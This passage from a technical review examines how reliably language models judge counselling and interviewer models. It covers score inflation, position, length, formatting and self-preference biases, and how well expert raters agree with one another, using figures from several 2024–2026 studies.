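| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 |

Empathy is the clearest case for relying on comparisons. The model raters inflated empathy scores more consistently than those for any other attribute, yet they ranked the interviewer models much as the experts did. For safety, they inflated scores little but agreed poorly with the experts on the ranking, so low inflation doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. The experts gave every interviewer model an average of at least 4.46 out of 5 for safety, which left little difference to detect.

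The high figures for empathy describe averages over about 1,000 replies per model, and even so they are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o as a rater runs from 0.33 to 0.89. Single replies are much harder. The average squared difference between a model rater's score and the experts' score can be split into two parts:

average squared difference = (average inflation)² + variance of the remaining differences

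For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy scores, the equation is 1.18 = 0.64² + 0.77. The square root of 0.77 is 0.88, so even after correction for inflation, the rater typically differed from the experts by almost a full point on a single reply. Some of that difference will come from inconsistency among the experts. But it means that a rater can rank models correctly over many conversations and still get many individual pairs wrong. The study also used only single replies, so it didn't test pacing or other skills that appear only over a whole session.

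### Choosing and scoring on the same conversations

Unlike these three studies, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) had its raters, four models, both score whole conversations and choose between them in pairs. It used recordings of strangers who had talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered questions about how the conversation had gone. The study measured each conversation's success by these answers. In one set of 1,000 pairs, the two conversations differed moderately in success. A second set paired the most successful conversations with the least successful ones.

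The table gives the percentage of correct results when the raters worked from transcripts.

| Rater | Moderate difference: scoring / choosing | Extreme difference: scoring / choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 66.4 / 52.2 | 94.3 / 55.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 63.5 / 50.0 | 73.4 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 59.8 / 61.3 | 71.4 / 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 / 64.8 | 90.3 / 91.0 |
| Always pick the longer transcript | 61.3 | 83.2 |

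The two smallest models did far worse when choosing than when scoring, because they picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. A rater that always picked the first conversation would be right exactly 50% of the time, since each pair appeared in both orders. The two larger models did slightly better when choosing, though Qwen3-Omni gained more on the extreme pairs. When Qwen3-Omni listened to the audio, however, it did better when scoring on both sets of pairs. Züfle and colleagues conclude that choosing has no clear advantage.

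This reading is fair for long conversations and models of this size, but it may not apply to ESC-Judge or PsychePass. The raters were much smaller than GPT-5, which gained so much from choosing. The paired conversations also came from different people talking about different things, whereas two sessions with Marta share a client and a problem, which should make them easier to compare directly. But full counselling sessions are long too, and a rater has to read two of them before it can choose. No rater, whichever way it answered, did much better on the moderately different pairs than the rule of picking the longer transcript.

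Researchers who prefer scores can also correct them. Züfle and colleagues recommend that each new model rater first score 32 conversations for which human scores exist. They then adjust its scores with a straight line:

corrected score = θ₀ + θ₁ × original score, with θ₁ above 0

The constant θ₀ corrects for generosity, and θ₁ corrects for using too much or too little of the scale. In a separate set of 200 calls about flight bookings, this correction brought the raters' score distributions about three to ten times closer together. It addresses the complaint that one rater's 4 is another's 3, which is a main reason for choosing instead of scoring. But because the line always slopes upwards, the correction can never change which of two transcripts a rater scores higher. GPT-5.5's and Fable 5's corrected scores would still have been higher for the one-line counsellor than for the structured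 one.

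## Biases of model raters and how well the remedies work

Besides scoring too generously, a model rater may choose a transcript because of its position in the prompt, its length, its formatting, or its similarity to the model's own writing. It may also give a different verdict when asked again. Researchers have measured most of these faults on chatbot answers, which are much shorter than counselling sessions, so the exact figures may not apply to those sessions.

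### Three measures of position bias

A rater with position bias favours a transcript for coming first or second in the prompt. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 model raters with three measures:

- Repetition stability: the rater answers the identical prompt several times. The measure is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, averaged over all prompts.
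- Position consistency: the rater sees each pair in both orders. The measure is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times.
- Preference fairness: this shows which way the contradictory verdicts lean. It runs from −1, if the rater always picks whichever answer came first, to 1, if it always picks the second. Zero means no lean.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of sessions with Marta in both orders and contradicts itself on 24. It picks whichever session came first in 18 of these pairs and whichever came second in 6. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the contradictions and subtract:

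6 × 6/24 − 18 × 18/24 = 1.5 − 13.5 = −12

The most extreme results possible with 100 pairs are −100 and 100, so preference fairness is −0.12, a mild lean towards the first position. Position consistency is 0.76. GPT-4o averaged the same two values on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots.

The table shows MT-Bench results for five of the raters, which had to pick a winner. Repetition stability comes from three runs per prompt, so it can be used to calculate how often two runs of the identical prompt disagree. If the three runs don't all agree, they split two to one. The prompt then has a stability of 2/3, and two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. The rate of disagreement between two runs is therefore 2 × (1 − repetition stability).

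| Rater | Repetition stability | Disagreement, identical prompts | Disagreement, swapped order | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable raters is not random variation. This is clearly true of GPT-4o, which almost never changed its answer to an identical prompt but changed its verdict on a quarter of pairs when the order changed. It is much less clear for o1-mini, the rater in ESC-Judge. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed almost as often as two runs in opposite orders, so most of its apparent position bias could be randomness. This comparison is rough because the repeated runs covered only a small sample of the questions,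 but it suggests that many of the ties caused by contradictory verdicts in ESC-Judge are noise that more runs could reduce.

A rater's lean toward one position also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost none on MT-Bench but favoured the second position on a set of software development tasks, with a preference fairness score of 0.22. GPT-4's score went from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on the software tasks. Researchers therefore can't measure a rater's lean on one kind of text and subtract it from verdicts on another.

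Position bias was strongly related to the difference in quality between the two answers but had little to do with length. Raters were consistent when one answer was much better and contradicted themselves most often when the two were close in quality. Position bias is therefore worst in comparisons between leading interviewer models, where reliable verdicts matter most for a ranking.

These raters are now old. Soumik (2026) tested five somewhat newer ones in a different paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*, and calls position bias negligible. The test used 50 pairs of identical answers, and the number of wins for each position never differed by more than two. But identical answers are an easy case, since a rater can see that the texts match and call a tie. When Claude Sonnet 4 compared different answers in both orders, 33% of the results were ties, either because it called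 a tie or because its two verdicts conflicted.

### What swapping the order can and can't do

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. Suppose a rater slightly favors whichever transcript comes first. If model A's transcript is better than model B's by more than this bias, A wins in both orders. If the gap is smaller, the first transcript wins each time, so A and B win once each and neither model gains an advantage.

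But the rater has still failed to say which session was better. Each of its two verdicts came from the order of the transcripts, and combining them produces a tie, not the verdict that an unbiased rater would have given. Over many pairs, these ties pull the models' results together. If the content of the transcripts decides 76% of pairs, and A wins 70% of those, A's share of the points is:

0.76 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.65

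The right model is still ahead, but by less, so the researchers need more clients to be confident of the result.

Soumik compared swapping with other remedies on two sets of answers. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers with human verdicts, including ties. In LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, but the other is superficially attractive. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar. The combined method asks the rater to reason step by step and score five criteria before choosing, then repeats this with the answers in the opposite order.

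| Rater | Simple prompt | Swapping only | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

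Swapping the order of the two answers lowers every rater's score on LLMBar, by up to 11 points, and Soumik advises against it for such material. Most of the loss probably comes from how ties are scored. A rater that changes its verdict when the order changes is right in one of the two orders, so a single run would be right on about half of such pairs. Swapping turns all of them into ties, which count as wrong. The loss would largely disappear under ESC-Judge's rule, which gives half a point for a tie.

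Reasoning first is the safest of these methods because it never lowered a rater's accuracy on either set. It can also make swapping more useful. With Claude Sonnet 4, the combined prompt reduced ties from 33% to 12.5%, as the rater contradicted itself less often.

### Interleaving the stages of two sessions

Position bias was a serious problem with full counselling sessions in PsychePass. Chen and colleagues ran every match in both orders, and the first position won 56.8% of verdicts while the second won 37.5%. A rater that chose the same session in both orders would give the two positions equal wins, so the 19-point gap means that order changed the result in at least 19% of matches.

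Their solution was to cut each session into stages and alternate which model's stage the rater reads first. The rater reads A's first stage, then B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on. Each model goes first in about half the stages, so any advantage from going first should cancel within a single reading. With an odd number of stages, one model still goes first one extra time, which is a reason to keep swapping the models' order as well. After this change, the models in the two positions won 47.4% and 46.0% of verdicts.

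This nearly removed the lean towards one position, but an even split doesn't establish that the verdicts are consistent. Any number of contradictory verdicts would give equal totals if half favoured the first position and half the second. In the terms of Shi and colleagues, the figures show good preference fairness but don't establish position consistency. Chen and colleagues also checked consistency for each pair of models and found it nearly perfect when one model was much stronger, but verdicts still changed when the models were similar in ability.

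Interleaving requires sessions with matching stages, which PsychePass gets by using a scripted client. It would be hard to apply to Marta's free conversations, where in the sixth message model A is planning dry days while model B is still discussing her evenings. Interleaving also breaks up each session, so a rater might find it harder to notice when an interviewer returns to an early remark at the right moment, or might credit one interviewer with something the other said. These mistakes would not show up in the position totals.

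### The order of the questions

Scoring one transcript at a time prevents a rater from favouring whichever transcript comes first or second, but the order of the scores in the rubric can still affect its choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six model raters a five-point scale with a description of each score, and varied the order of the descriptions. Every score appeared equally often in every place, so a rater unaffected by order would have chosen each place 20% of the time. Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 29% of the time for stories and 31% for summaries. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 26% of the time for stories and 28% for summaries.

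Changing the order of the scores gave a different best answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. For the raters that benefited from averaging over random orders, just three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

Xu and colleagues also found that when a rater scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria affects the scores. This matters for PsychePass, whose rater judges twelve dimensions in one call. Interleaving balances the positions of the two interviewers but not the order of the dimensions. Shuffling the order for each client would spread any effect across the dimensions, and ESC-Judge avoids the problem by making a separate call for each dimension.

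### Length

Early model raters tended to favour longer answers, and researchers responded by adjusting the results afterwards. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would have won if both answers had been equally long. In outline, the method separates the effect of length from the effect of the model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + λ × (length of A − length of B)

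λ measures how strongly the rater favours length. Setting the length difference to zero gives the corrected win rate. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.405. If A's greater length accounts for all of that, its corrected win rate is 50%.

Correcting for length works better for answers to factual questions than for counselling, where brevity can be part of the skill. The psychiatrist in Jha and colleagues' real sessions was terse. A length correction would estimate the result had the psychiatrist's messages been as long as a language model's, so it would no longer compare the two actual interviewers.

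Soumik measured the preference for length by having a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A similar test compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type.

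| Rater | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Not every rater preferred longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. All five raters could also recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the raters preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. None of the remedies reduced the length preference in every rater, so a team has to test the rater it intends to use.

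### Formatting and style

Four of the five model raters preferred markdown more strongly than they preferred longer answers. This preference is hard to justify as a judgment of quality, because two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model raters preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Having the raters reason before choosing helped only partly, lowering the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Swapping the order of the answers made almost no difference, since it doesn't change their formatting.

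Preventing differences in length and formatting is better than correcting for them, because bullet points are rarely useful in a typed counselling session. In PsychePass, Chen and colleagues told the six general-purpose models to avoid markdown and write about 100 words per message. But they let specialised counselling models with built-in instructions keep those instructions, so length and formatting may still have differed between the two groups. The general-purpose models took the first six places. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, broader knowledge and closer attention to instructions, but they don't test how much the length limit contributed.

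Removing markdown leaves subtler habits of style in place, such as constant reassurance. In *HEART*, model raters and people disagreed mainly on emotionally ambiguous conversations, where the human raters had no clear consensus and agreement fell to 61.3%. When the two disagreed, the model raters were more likely to choose a warm reply that could have fitted almost any conversation, such as one that said only that the speaker was sorry and that the situation sounded tough.

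For Marta, such a reply might be "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard." Model B's "You didn't choose to be here" is less obviously warm, but it responds to her situation. A rater with the tendency found in HEART could prefer the first reply because it contains more language that people associate with empathy. Separate verdicts on each dimension might not help, since the rater is most likely to make this mistake when judging empathy.

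HEART gives no figure for how often the raters made this choice, and they may also have made it because the model raters had a detailed scoring guide and the human raters had none. But the tendency fits how models write. When a classifier was used to identify 15 support strategies in the replies, people's replies had a more even mix, while the models relied heavily on a few strategies, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. If model raters also reward these strategies, an interviewer model could rank higher by using them more often, even with clients who need something else.

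Adding more model raters may not solve this. Two of HEART's model raters agreed on 85.9% of pairs on average, compared with 78.7% for a model rater and a person. Part of the difference could come from people being less consistent, since two people agreed on only 79.5%. The models may also share preferences that people don't have.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model rater's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality warrants. A rater that often chooses its own answers may simply have written better ones, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to establish self-preference.

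*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses reference verdicts, called gold judgments, to separate self-preference bias from real differences in answer quality. If a model rates its own answers highly and the gold judgments do too, the high rating is not evidence of bias. Much of Qwen2.5-72B's apparent self-preference may have been due to better answers. Larger models showed less of the bias than smaller ones. Models also showed it before they were trained as assistants, so that training can't be the only cause.

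*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) measures self-preference without reference verdicts. The researchers had 20 models answer 100 general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, in both orders, and a result counted only if the model chose its own answer both times.

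The researchers also measured how often each model chose a designated answer when comparing two answers by other models. They subtracted this baseline:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing another model's designated answer

| Rater | Own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
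| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the nine, so it would tend to underrate itself in a ranking that it judged. Better models were not reliably fairer, whereas *Beyond the Surface* found that larger models were fairer. Both results may be right if size helps but other differences between models matter more.

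Subtracting the baseline corrects for raters that often make inconsistent choices, but it doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The designated answer could come from any of the other models, so when a rater chooses consistently between two of them, the designated answer should win about half the time. The baseline is therefore about half the rate of consistent choices, whatever the reasons for those choices. If a rater prefers bullet points and uses more of them than the other models, it will choose its own answers for that reason, and the method will count this as self-preference.

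Removing bullet points would correct for a model rater's taste for formatting but not for a preference for its own writing as such, so the choice of remedy depends on which bias is present. The two may be hard to separate. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that raters favour familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write. This would explain why hiding the author's name doesn't remove the bias. It also implies that a rater could favour a related model with a similar style.

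That possibility affects PsychePass, where DeepSeek-R1 judged a group of models that included DeepSeek-V3.2. V3.2 finished last of the six general-purpose models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but another rater might have ranked it even lower. Yang and colleagues don't separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from its family. They also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, which picked the clearly better answer in 55% of pairs, little better than guessing. Their test required a single-letter answer, which may have suited this reasoning model badly, since DeepSeek-R1's verdicts in PsychePass were nearly always consistent when the two models being compared differed greatly in strength.

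### Remedies for self-preference

The simplest remedy is to stop raters from judging models from their own family, as *HEART* does. This requires at least two raters, and means that the models in a ranking are not all judged by the same ones. If one rater is stricter than another about warmth or brevity, the comparison may become unfair in a new way.

Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that made the rater choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the answer chosen on most criteria winning overall. In four models with high self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Asking the rater to reason before choosing, which improved accuracy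 in Soumik's tests, didn't reliably reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it slightly.

The result somewhat supports judging interviewers one dimension at a time. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the dimensions, because Yang and colleagues describe their baseline as direct choices in one place and as separate scores in another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, correct the ratings by using agreement among several raters. Their method starts from the Elo system, which updates a model's rating after each comparison:

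new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, which is usually fixed, controls how much one comparison counts. In UDA, a small neural network adjusts both K and the result after comparing the two answers with each other and with the answer the rater would give. Suppose K is normally 32 and the expected result is 0.5, so a win adds 16 points. If the winning answer closely resembles the rater's own, the network might reduce K to 10 and the result to 0.7, and the win would add only 2 points. The network learns from the average ratings of all the raters, without human verdicts.

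Before the correction, raters scored their own answers between 21% below and 56% above the other raters' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 open-ended prompts with human verdicts, the average correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This large improvement came from ten raters whose biases differed in direction.

Agreement can't correct a bias that most raters share, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The simplified model they use to justify the method makes this plain. It moves each rater's error part of the way towards the average error:

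new error = α × old error + (1 − α) × average error

Suppose three raters overrate a warm but generic interviewer by 20, 40 and 60 points, and α is one half. The correction changes their errors to 30, 40 and 50, so the raters agree more closely, but the average error is still 40. If HEART's model raters share a bias toward generic warmth, this kind of correction would preserve it, and only human verdicts could reveal it.

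### Verdicts that change from run to run

A rater can also be unbiased but unreliable, giving different verdicts on the same prompt. The two raters in *The Coin Flip Judge?* often did this on close pairs. Averages over a whole test set can hide the problem if most pairs are easy. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, more than half of the comparisons got the same verdict from at least 12 of the 15 raters.

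Setting the temperature to zero makes a rater's output less random, but it may not make the verdict any sounder. A rater that would choose A in 55% of runs at a normal temperature may choose A every time at zero, so the researchers can no longer see that the comparison was close.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict is more informative than a single run. If a rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better interviewer in each run and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs is right 65% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 73% of the time. The gain is modest for the number of calls, and adding new simulated clients would usually improve the ranking more.

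Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs also strengthens any bias in the rater. If a bias toward reassurance gives the rater a 60% chance of choosing the worse interviewer, the majority of nine independent runs will be wrong 73% of the time. High repetition stability therefore shows only that a rater is predictable. Researchers need several runs in each order to tell randomness from position bias. ESC-Judge uses one run in each order, which can't separate the two.

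### Whether choosing makes surface biases worse

When a rater must choose between two transcripts, small differences can determine which one it picks, even if they are irrelevant to quality. Suppose interviewers A and B are equally good, but B's reassuring phrases raise the rater's opinion by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Scored separately, they might average 4.0 and 4.2, which most readers would regard as close. If the difference between their scores varies randomly around that average gap with a standard deviation of 0.2, B wins 84% of direct comparisons, which looks like a clear victory.

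If B is actually worse by 0.1 points, the rater still puts it 0.1 ahead on average, so B wins 69% of comparisons. Separate scores would also put the wrong interviewer first, but readers could see that the gap is small and doubt the ranking. They can't see this from the win rate, because each verdict records only which interviewer won.

Direct comparison could also add bias by drawing the rater's attention to the most visible differences between two texts. Results so far vary by rater. Züfle and colleagues' two smallest raters did much worse when choosing between texts than when scoring them. Zhang and colleagues cite results on a general benchmark in which GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when choosing and 88.0% when scoring, while smaller models tended to do better when scoring. These results are a reason to use a strong rater for pairwise comparison, but they don't show how direct comparison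 affects particular biases, such as a preference for warmth.

A direct test would be to add reassuring phrases to the interviewer's messages in one transcript and change nothing else. The rater would score the original and the padded version separately, then compare them. If it gave them almost the same score but chose the padded version nine times out of ten, its verdicts on close pairs would be unreliable.

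### One model family as client, interviewer and rater

These biases can combine when related models play more than one role. In the Evoke-Sim experiment, GPT-5.2 played counsellor, client and rater. All the counsellors were the same model with different instructions, so a preference for its own writing couldn't favour one of them for being the only GPT model. But if GPT-5.2 treats a certain phrase as empathic, a counsellor whose instructions encourage that phrase may get a warmer response from the client and then a higher score from the rater.

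The risk is greater when the family's model is compared with others. A simulated client may open up more readily to messages that resemble what its own model would write. A rater could then reasonably take the extra disclosure as a sign of the interviewer's skill. Replacing only the rater wouldn't remove this advantage, because the extra disclosure would already be in the transcript.

In the CARS experiment, DeepSeek-v3.2, which had the second-highest self-preference in the study by Yang and colleagues, served as client, rater and competitor. It still scored below GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 with both kinds of client. Any advantage from these overlapping roles was therefore too small to put it first, but may have narrowed the gap. PsychePass separates the roles more, using a Doubao model from ByteDance to play the clients and DeepSeek-R1 as the rater.

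Researchers can estimate how much raters favour models from their own family by having a model from each family judge the same transcripts. Suppose interviewer models X and Y come from different families. The rater from X's family gives X 60% of the points, and the rater from Y's family gives X 48%. Both judged the same sessions, so the 12-point difference comes from the raters. If each rater favours its own family by the same amount, that amount is 6 points, and the best estimate of X's share is the average, 54%. If one rater is more biased than the other, the average is somewhat wrong, and a third rater from an unrelated family would help.

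The simulated client can also be swapped for a model from another family, but this requires new sessions because a different client changes the conversation. If interviewer X beats interviewer Y only with clients from X's own family, the lead probably reflects how well X and those clients suit each other. If X wins with both kinds of client and both raters, favouritism within a family is unlikely to explain the result, although all the models may still share a preference that a human expert would reject.

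## Expert raters: how far they agree with one another and with the model

A model rater can be consistent and still prefer the worse interviewer. To check for this, researchers give some of the same comparisons to people with clinical training. Their verdicts are a useful standard only if other experts would agree with them, so a study has to measure how far its experts agree with one another before comparing them with the model.

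### How researchers run an expert comparison

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write better replies to people with mental health problems, and wanted to know whether clinicians preferred it to the original version. Six licensed clinicians in active practice, recruited through professional networks and paid $300 an hour, read 100 posts from mental health forums, each with one reply from the trained model and one from the original, side by side.

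Clinicians saw the two replies without model names and in random left-right order. For each of seven criteria, including empathy, safety and overall preference, they could choose either reply or mark the two as equally good or bad. The form defined every criterion. The reply with more votes won, and equal votes counted as a tie.

Rater preparation varies a lot between studies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists had a 90-minute session to go through the scales, practise on spare examples and discuss where they differed. The raters in *HEART* had no definitions to learn and qualified by passing quality checks rather than by clinical training.

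Full sessions take a long time to read, so some studies use excerpts. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026), 20 licensed therapists judged excerpts from simulated sessions in which the relationship between client and counsellor breaks down and the counsellor tries to repair it. Each therapist read five excerpts in random order, each running from four exchanges before the breakdown to two after the repair. They also saw the client's profile and the counsellor's written plan for the repair. The plan makes the counsellor's reasoning easier to follow, but a rater may then give credit for something the counsellor planned but didn't convey to the client.

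Some researchers ask raters to explain their choices. In *DischargeSim*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a nurse and a physician compare simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital and highlight the good and bad passages behind each choice. HEART's raters explained their choices in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations by theme. When people and model raters chose the same reply, they mentioned or left out the same themes 68% of the time. This suggests that they had similar reasons, but some of the agreement would occur by chance because a theme that neither mentioned counted as a match.

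### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written them. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist, which ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. With all factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

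Averaging the scores of several raters helps, by a known amount:

ICC of the average of k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For three psychiatrists, this gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, the value Jafari and colleagues report. If further psychiatrists resembled these three, a panel would need nine members to reach 0.75, which is excellent under the guideline, and 32 members to reach it for boundaries and disclaimers.

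Jafari and colleagues think larger panels are the wrong remedy for the disagreement, because the psychiatrists differed in principle and not by mistake. In interviews afterwards, psychiatrist A cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, and B about whether it would lead the person to seek help. C looked for awareness of the user's culture and openness about the limits of AI. On boundaries, C gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A averaged 3.82 on this factor and C averaged 2.13.

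They also doubt that discussion would settle such differences. Discussion makes sense only if there is a right answer to find, and as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists had also already spent 90 minutes on the scales, and a longer session might only have taught them to conform.

The psychiatrists differed consistently. Across all factors, A gave a higher score than C in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%. It is less certain that these differences reflected clinical philosophy, because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, and a difference in outlook can't be separated from one person's strictness. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so it is unknown how often they would have contradicted themselves. Part of the evidence for C's outlook is also doubtful. The paper interprets C's averages of over 4.7 for severity and likelihood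 of harm as a sign that C saw more harm than the others. But it also describes 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw less harm.

The ICC may also be low because the four models, all capable, wrote replies of similar quality. The ICC depends on how much the replies differ, as well as on how much the raters disagree. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three, roughly as if two raters had given a 4 and the third a 5. Disagreements this small would lower the ICC less if some of the replies had been terrible.

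Pairwise comparison would remove the effect of some raters being stricter than others, but raters could still disagree because they have different priorities. Suppose one interviewer tells Marta to see her doctor before she stops drinking suddenly, and another asks what her evenings would be like without the wine. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may choose the warning, while one who mainly wants to keep her talking may choose the question.

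Raters disagreed more on the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. They disagreed as much about hallucinations as about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Psychiatrists also disagree when they assess patients in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5 diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

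### Why other experts agreed more

Experts in some studies agreed far better than Jafari and colleagues found. In PsychePass, Chen and colleagues had two counsellors, each with over 1,000 hours of experience, judge 30 of the tournament's comparisons. Two studies that used scores also report higher agreement. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people scored the work of counselling models, and in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored how far a reply soothed the person, reframed the problem or endorsed what the person had said.

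| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement among the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 counsellors | Choosing | Kappa 0.85–0.96 |
| Yao and colleagues | Nurse and physician | Choosing | Kappa 0.72 |
| *HEART* | Pool of 15, not clinicians | Choosing | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues | 6 clinicians | Choosing | Fleiss' kappa 0.18 for safety, 0.05 overall |
| *PsychAgent* | 2 people | Scoring | Weighted kappa 0.68 |
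| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts | Scoring | Weighted kappa 0.40–0.80 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Scoring | ICC 0.09–0.30 |

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement. The measures are not interchangeable, but the differences in agreement are too large for the choice of measure to explain.

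In Beikzadeh and colleagues' study, clinicians chose between replies and barely agreed on which was better overall. The two human raters in PsychAgent gave scores and agreed fairly well. So having raters choose instead of score can't be the main reason for high agreement.

Shared training doesn't explain much of the difference in agreement either. The nurse and the physician agreed well despite coming from different professions, and the three psychiatrists agreed less well even though they had the same profession and a joint practice session. Still, two counsellors may happen to share a school of thought, and a panel of six is more likely to contain several.

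Easy pairs explain more of the difference in agreement. HEART compared responders ranging from GPT-5, which won 86% of its comparisons, to the original crowd workers, who won 11%, so many pairs would have had an obvious winner. Beikzadeh and colleagues compared only two versions of the same small model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, found the same pattern among model raters, which agreed least when comparing two sizes of one model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. Overall, they agreed on 78% of pairs, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.39.

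Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing and 0.40 on whether it endorsed the person's view. Beikzadeh and colleagues' clinicians agreed more about safety than about overall preference. Most dimensions in PsychePass concern a planned moment, such as whether the interviewer remembered the client's trouble with her brother, and two counsellors can usually agree about that. These differences are a further reason to judge dimensions separately.

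### PsychePass: strong agreement until the models are close

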